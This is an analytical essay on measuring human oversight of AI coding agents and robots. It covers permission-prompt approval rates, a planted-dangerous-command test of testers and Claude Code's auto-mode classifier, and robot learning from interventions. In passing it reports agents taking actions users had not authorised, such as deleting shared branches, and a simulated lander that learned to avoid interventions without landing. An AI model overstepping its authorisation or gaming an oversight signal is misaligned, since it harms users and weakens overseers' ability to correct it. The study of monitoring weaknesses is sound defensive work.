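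The share of changes that needed steering should not be treated as an error rate. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. If choosing an approach counts as steering, even a flawless agent would need steering in most changes, because somebody has to decide what the software should do.

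The share also doesn't show that the help was needed, because an engineer's rewrite hides what would have happened without it, just as a driver's takeover does. A careful engineer who rewrites everything would raise the share even if most of the original code was fine.

The share also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose an agent makes ten small edits and a human helps with one. The share that needed a human is 10% if each edit counts as a separate change, but 100% if the team submits all ten as one.

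This is why the 88% can be correct even though The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of new Google code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing it. If an engineer writes two lines of a 200-line change and AI writes the rest, the change counts as having a human contribution, although AI wrote 99% of it.

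OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. The gap between this figure and the 12% of Google DeepMind's changes that needed no human doesn't show that OpenAI is far ahead, because research tasks and code changes are different units. Failed tasks also lower OpenAI's figure, while Google DeepMind's may leave out changes that engineers abandon.

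These figures are still useful because they describe real work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation. If Google DeepMind kept its definition fixed, a fall from 88% to 60% would show that human involvement was shrinking. To show whether the agents were making fewer mistakes, the company would have to separate changes in which a human chose the goal from those in which a human corrected an error.

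### Supervision in a biology lab

A log of approvals and interruptions contains little information about how people discover that an agent has gone wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology lab that tests agents, including Claude Code, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists run the agents under set conditions and examine the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

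In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. It produced a tidy file, and the numbers fell within the accepted range. The team found only by reviewing the steps that the agent had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

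If a scientist had supervised this run in Claude Code, the log might well have contained no interruptions. An approval prompt would have helped only if the scientist had read the proposed code closely enough to notice the missing step. The run could also have passed a success measure based on its output, just as it initially passed the lab's own test.

The lead researcher described a subtler danger in a task that classified whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for the difference, every label is attached to the wrong video frame, yet the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The researcher first checked such analyses against knowledge of how flies walk. Their left and right legs alternate, so the legs' traces on a graph should too.

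Reading everything the agent writes is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. At 240 words a minute, that would take ten minutes to read, but the median turn in the earlier study lasted 45 seconds.

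Passi and Singh agree with Anthropic that a human approval step does not guarantee effective supervision. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action but to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Passi and Singh doubt that current products let users do this. They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one because its users become complacent.

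The lab cases give their doubts limited support. Passi and Singh describe specialists who were looking for failures, so the cases don't show how often hidden errors occur in everyday programming. Software is also easier to test than much scientific work, as Anthropic points out, and running the program may expose an ordinary bug.

Much of the checking also happens after the session ends, when colleagues review the code. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which agents greatly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software companies shipped. Review times rose by 49% and review requests nearly doubled, according to a French account of the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage de logiciels*. If a reviewer sends back the fix for the double charges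 because it breaks refunds, the record of the original session can still show that the user approved everything and never interrupted.

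## A test of permission prompts with planted dangerous commands

Researchers could learn more about supervisors from an approval log if they knew which of the approved actions were dangerous. They can arrange this with a planted fault, which is a fault inserted on purpose to see whether the supervisor catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such a test on permission prompts and gives figures on how users answer them in ordinary work.

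### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

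The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports the number that only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

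Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But people who approve everything immediately get through more prompts, and if they received most of the late commands, that could explain part of the drop even if nobody grew tired.

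There were enough testers that chance has little effect on the overall figure (the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%). How well the figure applies to ordinary programming is less certain. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they had less to lose and may have known less about what a command would affect. But they knew someone was watching, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic found that, among real work sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So users do approve such actions outside the laboratory. The comparison between the modes is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

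The company was also arguing for its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands were caught, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, provides some of the missing data on how often safe commands are blocked. An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

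### What a 97% approval rate can hide

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't mean that 97% of the agent's proposed actions are sound, because testers in the experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The table below is a hypothetical calculation, not Anthropic's. It assumes that users refuse dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, and shows four very different mixtures of safe and dangerous commands that would all produce a 97% approval rate.

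| Dangerous commands per 10,000 prompts | Dangerous, refused | Dangerous, approved | Harmless, refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 97% |
| 100 | 14 | 86 | 286 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 136 | 864 | 164 | 97% |
| 2,200 | 299 | 1,901 | 1 | 97% |

The last two rows are implausible because most commands in a coding session are routine, but we know that from general knowledge of programming, not from the approval rate. The rate can also make the agent look worse than it is. In the first row, every command is harmless, but users still refuse 3% of them for reasons other than danger, such as wanting to run a command themselves.

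Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March and 97% about five months later, so refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have grown more tired of prompts. Users who often refused may also have switched to auto mode.

Users also decide which commands trigger a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, 43% of users had a rule that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only commands that users had not exempted.

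*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that 80 involved actions that users had let through automatically. Some users had switched off the permission prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

The switch to auto mode will make later approval rates hard to compare with the 97%. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so manual approvals increasingly come from people who chose to keep manual prompts. Claude Code also returns to manual prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row. Dangerous commands are probably far more common in those prompts than in the old ones.

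### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. If plans and commands seemed equally troubling to users, the signal detection model would put their tolerance threshold at about 0.3 for plans and 1.9 for commands. The true gap is probably smaller, because a plan is more likely to contain something the user dislikes, and rejecting a plan can just mean asking for a different approach.

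However, users have good reasons to apply different thresholds to plans and commands. A user sees a plan before the work starts and can correct it with a sentence, whereas refusing a command interrupts a task already under way. Commands also arrive far more often, sometimes hundreds of times a day, so examining every one takes much more time.

The two requests also differ in how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and displays of edited lines are the most informative, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Without that information, a user with a high threshold for refusing also has poor sensitivity,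 meaning trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Lowering the threshold alone would mostly make that user refuse safe commands.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference small enough to be chance. How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review an agent's actions.

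Knowing about the risks did not make developers stricter either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relies on self-reports, and people who click through prompts without thinking may underestimate how often they do it.

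Thresholds can differ even between two prompts in the same format. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were planted and went beyond what the user had requested. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Nobody had requested either action, but the call could seem helpful and the post intrusive. Approving the call counts as a miss if a fault means any unauthorised action, but may not if it means a harmful one.

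Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also found that decisions depended on context: an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired. A tool that learned from such approvals would permanently allow actions the user had approved only out of fatigue.

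### High thresholds and inattention

The 13.6% refusal rate does not separate testers who read the command and accepted it from testers who never read it. With the ordinary 3% refusal rate as a rough false-alarm rate, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of only about 0.8 and a threshold of 1.9. A much simpler explanation fits equally well. Testers may have read one prompt in seven and refused every dangerous command they read, which would also give a refusal rate of about 14%.

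Inattention seems likelier than a high threshold to explain most of the approvals, because the command was clearly dangerous and a high threshold mainly hides weak signals. Some testers may still have read the command and approved it because the environment was artificial and nothing of theirs was at risk. Recording how long each tester looked at the prompt, or asking afterwards what it contained, would help distinguish these testers from the inattentive ones.

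Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. The people in Yan's study who approved each action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, and still approved 40% of the planted actions. They refused only about 6% of the actions that the task required. Those two rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.8, so they could tell planted actions from required ones fairly well but still approved many of the planted ones.

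Yan also tested whether people would supervise better with fewer prompts. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules, and then approved 67% of the planted actions it was asked about. The share of planted actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve each action. Yan added some of this group's participants after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts automatically bring closer scrutiny.

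People who do take their time can still miss a planted defect. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks where the agent's code was wrong but passed the visible checks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many dangerous commands there were, but two reviewers who check the same commands separately can give an estimate. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries tags.

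Anthropic's figures allow a test of this method, because the true number is known. The calculation is not Anthropic's. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 14.6%. If those 937 are a fair sample of all the dangerous commands, the testers' 143 refusals should also be 14.6% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978.

The true number is 1,053, so the estimate of 978 is only 7% too low. But the purpose of the estimate is to find how many commands both the testers and the classifier missed, and it is much less accurate for that. Together they caught 943 commands, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when they actually missed 110.

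The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that each is equally likely to catch a command whether or not the other does. But the classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused, compared with 88% of those they approved. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since a 95% interval around the estimate runs from about 947 to 1,009.

Some commands were probably more obviously dangerous than others, both to people and to the classifier. Suppose there are 500 obvious faults and 500 obscure ones, and each of two reviewers independently catches 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the obscure ones. Each reviewer finds 500 faults, and 340 of them are the same. The estimated total is then 500 × 500 / 340, or about 735, although there are 1,000 faults. The estimate is too low because the reviewers overlap heavily on the obvious faults, which makes them look more thorough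 than they are.

If testers skip prompts regardless of what the prompts contain, the 143 and the 137 shrink in the same proportion and the estimate stays the same on average. A careless supervisor can therefore still be useful as a second reviewer, although a smaller overlap makes the estimate less precise.

A company that wanted to use the method on real sessions would have to run the classifier silently alongside human approvals, because in auto mode the classifier replaces them. Someone would also have to confirm that each flagged command was really dangerous, which was known in advance in the experiment. Real sessions may also contain too few dangerous commands for a stable estimate. If users refuse 3 dangerous commands and the classifier flags 18, the estimated total is 18 if the classifier flagged all 3 of the refused commands, and 27 if it flagged only 2 of them.

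### Rare faults in airports and hospitals

Airports have made planted faults a routine part of supervision. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to some of the bags that security officers inspect. Many countries require this software, which is meant both to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too much. Anthropic's testers each faced a single planted command, which can measure a group but gives almost no information about any one person.

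Planted images sometimes look unrealistic, so an officer who has learned to recognise a badly inserted gun may do well on the test and still miss a real one. A planted command has the same weakness if it is unrelated to the task.

People also catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare, as they would under a stricter threshold. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image, so some misses are closer to inattention.

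The effect appears among experts in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, so half the cases they saw were cancers. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

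A test with frequent planted faults can therefore overstate how well people supervise in ordinary work. Yan's participants, who blocked 60% of the planted actions, faced one in more than a third of their prompts. Anthropic's testers faced only one per session, which is closer to real conditions. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't all be attributed to rarity.

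The rarity of faults also distorts the record of an improving agent. As its faults become less frequent, supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of them, so justified interventions decline faster than faults do.

Encountering faults can make people check more carefully again for a while. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study where airport screeners inspected five sets of bags, with frequent threats only in the fourth. Their detection improved in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people.

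*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. If a company planted bursts of dangerous commands, the extra scrutiny would probably lead supervisors to refuse more harmless ones too.

Researchers can use the catch rate from planted faults to correct an ordinary log. If users refused 14 commands that reviewers later confirmed as dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of such commands, then about 103 dangerous commands reached users. This works only if the planted faults are as easy to recognise as the real ones. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. A busy user could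 easily assume that this was what they had asked for. If people catch fewer than 13.6% of mistakes like this one, the true number is higher than 103.

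## Robots trained on human interventions

Robotics researchers use interventions as training data. For example, a person watches a robot arm try to fit a peg into a hole, takes over with a hand controller when the attempt goes wrong, and then gives control back. An algorithm uses the recording to update the robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions. The supervisor's threshold therefore affects how the robot behaves as well as how reliable it looks.

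The recording contains the correction, the moment of the takeover, and long stretches when the person did nothing. Different algorithms learn from different parts of it, so they rely on different assumptions about why people step in.

### Copying the correction

The simplest approach is to imitate the supervisor. An algorithm called HG-DAgger trains on the supervisor's actions during interventions and discards everything else. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, express its loss through a cost C(s, a), which the policy assigns to each action a in each situation s. The robot picks the action with the lowest cost. If the supervisor chose action a, the loss is the sum, over every other action a′, of

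max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)).

The loss reaches zero when no alternative scores better than the supervisor's action. This method assumes that the correction is close to the best available action. It does not use the timing of the takeover, but the supervisor's threshold still determines which situations receive a correction.

A robot trained without regard to when the supervisor steps in can keep the fault that prompted the intervention. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which a robot first turns left or right. Turning left always leads to a takeover, and turning right never does. A robot that always turns left and then reproduces the correction perfectly has a loss of zero, yet the supervisor has to take over on every run.

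*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives corrections extra weight, which keeps some of the information in the timing of interventions. It assumes that people step in when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, such as a narrow opening, and return control once the robot is through.

### Penalising the moment of intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy using the supervisor's decision to take over. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. For example, when a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, this shows that the preceding seconds went badly, even though it doesn't show the car the best way to drive.

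RLIF doesn't need good corrections, but it does need the timing to be informative. In its simulated experiments, the supervisor compares two values, where the value Q(s, a) is the reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. The supervisor steps in with a high probability, such as 95%, if

Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ,

and with a low probability otherwise. Here δ is the tolerance threshold, and the accuracy of Q plays the part of sensitivity.

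A supervisor's sensitivity strongly affects how well the robot performs. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated walking task in which a near-optimal policy scores 100. With a supervisor who walked badly but was good at judging when to step in, the robot scored 103. It scored 67 with a mediocre judge, 34 with a poor one, and 19 when the supervisor stepped in at random.

The threshold affects how much the method can guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible policy. Part of the limit comes from the supervisor's own imperfections, and the rest is

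δε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from those of the policies that the supervisor acts and judges by, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, this term is 2 for a supervisor with δ = 0.2 and 5 for one with δ = 0.5, on a scale that runs to 100. A robot trained by the tolerant supervisor may still do well, but the guarantee is weaker.

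### Treating silence as acceptance

Most of a recording contains no intervention. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed learning from those stretches too, on the assumption that a supervisor who does nothing finds the robot's behaviour good enough. Their algorithm labels the last few steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as acceptable. It then tries to keep the cost of acceptable actions below a fixed boundary B and the cost of bad ones above it, with these losses:

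- acceptable action: max(0, C(s, a) − B)
- bad action: max(0, B − C(s, a))
- supervisor's correction: the copying loss above, multiplied by a weight λ.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed 560 recorded steps to stop hitting the wall, while the method needed 1,120. But HG-DAgger had learned mainly from abrupt recoveries, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than that of the car that also learned from periods when the supervisor did not step in.

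The method assumes that the supervisor is watching and takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. If the supervisor looks away for a minute, the method labels whatever the robot does in that minute as good enough. Similarly, an algorithm that treated approval as evidence that a command was acceptable would have learned that most of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment were fine.

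The supervisor's threshold also affects how fast the robot learns. In a driving simulator, Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold from very strict to very tolerant. The strict supervisor kept the robot from making mistakes it could have learned from, so training took more of the supervisor's time. The most tolerant supervisor hardly intervened, and the robot failed to learn. An intermediate threshold worked best.

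### Two supervisors and one robot

Real projects often have several supervisors. Suppose a robot's grasp is worse than the best available action by 0.3. One supervisor steps in when the shortfall exceeds 0.2, the other when it exceeds 0.5. RLIF gives the grasp a reward of −1 when the strict supervisor is on duty and 0 when the tolerant one is. If each works half the time and the algorithm pools the data, it learns a penalty of 0.5.

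That figure is the average of two supervisors' conflicting judgments, so it depends on how often each one works. If the strict supervisor takes 80% of the shifts, the penalty rises to 0.8, even though the robot's grasp is the same.

| Shortfall of the action | Strict supervisor | Tolerant supervisor | Penalty, equal shifts | Penalty, strict supervisor on 80% of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |
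| 0.30 | Steps in | Waits | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | Steps in | Waits | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | Steps in | Steps in | 1 | 1 |

Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the robot can pick up a cup by the handle, with a shortfall of 0.30, or by the rim, with a shortfall of 0.45. If the strict supervisor happens to watch 80% of the handle attempts but only 20% of the rim attempts, the robot learns a penalty of 0.8 for the handle and 0.2 for the rim, so it prefers the rim, the worse grasp.

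The other two methods respond differently to the same disagreement. With copying, only the strict supervisor corrects the grasp, so the robot learns that person's way of doing it. With silence as acceptance, the data label the grasp both bad and good enough. If a share p of the labels comes from the strict supervisor, the average loss is

p · max(0, B − C) + (1 − p) · max(0, C − B),

which is smallest at C = B for any mixture of the two. The disputed grasp ends up exactly on the boundary. This makes the method less sensitive to the rota than RLIF, at least when the policy is flexible enough to fit each situation separately.

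Recording who was on duty would remove much of the problem. An analyst who knew both supervisors' thresholds could infer from their disagreement that the shortfall is between 0.2 and 0.5, which is more than either record shows alone. Spencer and colleagues left differences between supervisors to future work.

### A lander that never lands

Even a single, consistent supervisor can train a robot to behave badly by being too tolerant. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained robots under simulated supervisors who stopped them whenever an action's shortfall exceeded a threshold. When the threshold is near zero, only the best behaviour avoids interventions, so a robot that learns to avoid them also learns to do the task. As the threshold rises, more policies avoid interventions, including many bad ones. RLIF worked well with strict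 supervisors and got worse as they became more tolerant.

In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land, and the supervisor intervened only when the spacecraft was descending too fast near the ground. The spacecraft trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided interventions but failed at the task.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to start from an earlier policy that has some idea of the task, and to penalise the robot for departing from that policy as well as for provoking interventions. Their spacecraft landed, and the method consistently beat RLIF. But the method depends on the earlier policy containing useful knowledge. When the researchers built one from the intervention signal alone, further training left its success rate at almost 50%. They used no human supervisors, because they could not have controlled a person's threshold precisely.

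### A cost for stepping in

Another approach is to model the supervisor's decision explicitly. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference is worth the effort. In their model, the probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, supervisor's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution from the signal detection model and c is the cost of stepping in. Statisticians call this a probit model. The expectation covers what the supervisor believes the robot will do, because a person has to decide before seeing the next action. A supervisor with little trust in a robot may therefore take over from one that was about to act correctly, as some drivers do with cars.

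When the threshold c is high, supervisors intervene rarely and only for large errors, so the data consist mostly of periods without intervention, which provide little information about small faults. A low c produces many corrections to copy, but a takeover is then weak evidence of a fault. At c = 0, for example, the supervisor steps in half the time even when the robot would have done equally well.

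The two supervisors from the earlier example fit this model if c is 0.2 for the strict one and 0.5 for the tolerant one. Suppose their judgement varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the grasp falls short by 0.3, the strict supervisor steps in 84% of the time and the tolerant one 2%. If an algorithm wrongly assumed c = 0.2 for the tolerant supervisor, it would estimate a shortfall of zero, as if the grasp were as good as the supervisor's own. If it assumed c = 0.5 for the strict one, it would estimate a shortfall of 0.6, twice the true figure.

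MILE trains the policy and a model of the supervisor's expectations together. It separately penalises errors in predicting when the supervisor intervened and what they did. On a real robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the copying methods improved little.

Korkmaz and Bıyık chose c for each task, not for each person, and in simulation they tuned it so that supervisors intervened less than 30% of the time. Ten human participants, who were given no instructions on how often to step in, intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model still predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

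### What eight people did

*Q-OIL* tests that last point. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the participants'.

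The robot's individual actions were about as good just before interventions as at other times. Its progress was not. People tended to take over after the estimated value of the situation had levelled off or fallen for several steps. The researchers turned this into a rule in which the supervisor becomes more likely to intervene if

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ,

where V is the value of the situation, or roughly how close the robot is to finishing. The best fit had k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

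Because δ is negative, the fitted rule detects setbacks more than stalls, which is odd for a rule about stalled progress. A robot that stands still has zero change in V and does not meet the condition. If V runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks by 1% for each step still to go, a robot 50 steps from the goal would have to end up about 80 steps away within nine steps to meet it, perhaps by dropping the object.

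According to the study's protocol, participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instruction may also have shaped their behaviour, and so the result.

The progress rule predicted interventions in held-out data better than a rule based on single actions did, but neither was accurate.

| Model of the supervisor | Flagged moments that were real interventions | Real interventions flagged |
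|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than four in five of the progress rule's alarms were false. Most of what decides when a person steps in remains unexplained.

Late interventions create a problem for RLIF, because the step just before the takeover may be a sensible attempt to recover from an earlier mistake. Reinforcement learning can in principle assign the blame to that earlier mistake, but RLIF performed worse when Pronovost and colleagues added a delay to their simulated supervisor. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that late interventions are also less useful for teaching a robot to avoid errors. They ask the supervisor for limited information about how long the delay was, and use it to estimate which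 earlier situations the robot should avoid.

### Corrections worse than demonstrations

The *Q-OIL* data also undermine the assumption that human corrections are good actions to copy. *Q-OIL* scored each human action by how long the task would take after it, relative to the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Ordinary demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, averaged 1.91, while corrections averaged 3.16. In 30% of the intervention segments, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

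Part of the gap between 1.91 and 3.16 may come from the measure. A mistake that adds ten steps gives a score of 3 when the goal is five steps away but only 1.2 when it is 50 steps away, so the average depends on where in the task people intervene. The reference policy may also solve the task differently, such as by grasping an object from the other side, which makes a reasonable human action look slow.

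Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that the quality of human guidance varies within a task. People acted consistently when picking up a decorative knot, but much less consistently when the work required precision. Their algorithm keeps the robot close to the average human action where people are consistent and lets it explore where they are not. The algorithm reached 90% success in at most half the time a leading method needed. It accounts for inconsistent corrections but not for differences in when people step in.

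The *Q-OIL* algorithm gives a small bonus to the steps under human control, so that the robot explores what the person tried without having to copy it. A separate value estimate keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps that led to the takeover. RLIF penalises those earlier steps instead, so the same intervention can produce a reward in one algorithm and a penalty in the other.

### Choosing an algorithm with a simulated supervisor

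Experiments with people are slow, so researchers usually compare algorithms using simulated supervisors. *Q-OIL* tested this practice by having four people supervise six algorithms on two tasks, for 48 runs in total, and ranking the algorithms by final success rate. It then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors: one based on progress, one based on single actions, and one random. Only the progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly.

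The probability of getting all six places right by luck is 1 in 720, so the match is unlikely to be chance. However, there is only one ranking, and it comes from four people. Two of the algorithms, including RLIF, failed to learn in the time available, so their relative order may mean little. Both the original study and the ranking used Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, so the rule may fit other work less well.

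A developer with a wrong model of the supervisor can choose the wrong algorithm, because each algorithm relies on the supervisor having particular habits. Suppose a simulated supervisor reacts at once to every poor action and then demonstrates a nearly perfect correction. Copying the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, will work well, since every example is good and starts where the trouble starts. If the developer therefore chooses HG-DAgger but hires people who wait for a setback and correct it clumsily, the robot will learn to imitate their clumsy recoveries.

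The *Q-OIL* experiments show this pattern. HG-DAgger had an advantage when the supervisor stepped in based on single actions. It was also competitive when the simulated corrections were perfect, but it fell behind as the corrections got worse. A simulated supervisor that follows the rule an algorithm assumes tends to make that algorithm look better than it is, and RLIF's main simulated tests had this weakness.

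Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real person, and it learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes. The failure in the *Q-OIL* comparison doesn't contradict this, because the tasks and time limits were different. The supervisors also differed, and neither study measured how much that contributed to the different results.

### Differences between the participants

The appendices of *Q-OIL* report some results for each participant. For all eight, progress was lower before a takeover than at other times, and corrections were less efficient than demonstrations. The human's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

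The appendices do not include data on how tolerant each person was. The researchers fitted the same k and δ to all participants and tasks because they wanted a general rule that would transfer to new tasks. They found that people share a pattern, but people who share it could still have very different thresholds, since one might step in after a small setback and another only after a large one.

The study has about 25,000 steps per participant, so a natural next step would be to fit a separate δ for each person. But these values would not be cleanly comparable, because each robot was learning from its own supervisor and the robots behaved differently after the first few minutes. Showing everyone the same recorded attempts and asking when they would take over would avoid this problem.

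### Falling intervention rates

Researchers often take a falling intervention rate as a sign that the robot is learning. Luo and colleagues plot this rate beside the success rate for a simulated hand that learns to turn a pen, and find that interventions decline as the hand improves. Pronovost and colleagues suggest that training could stop once the rate falls below a chosen level. *Q-OIL* uses the rate to measure human effort. On a task where two arms had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, the supervisor intervened 17 times with the paper's method and 36 times with the strongest alternative.

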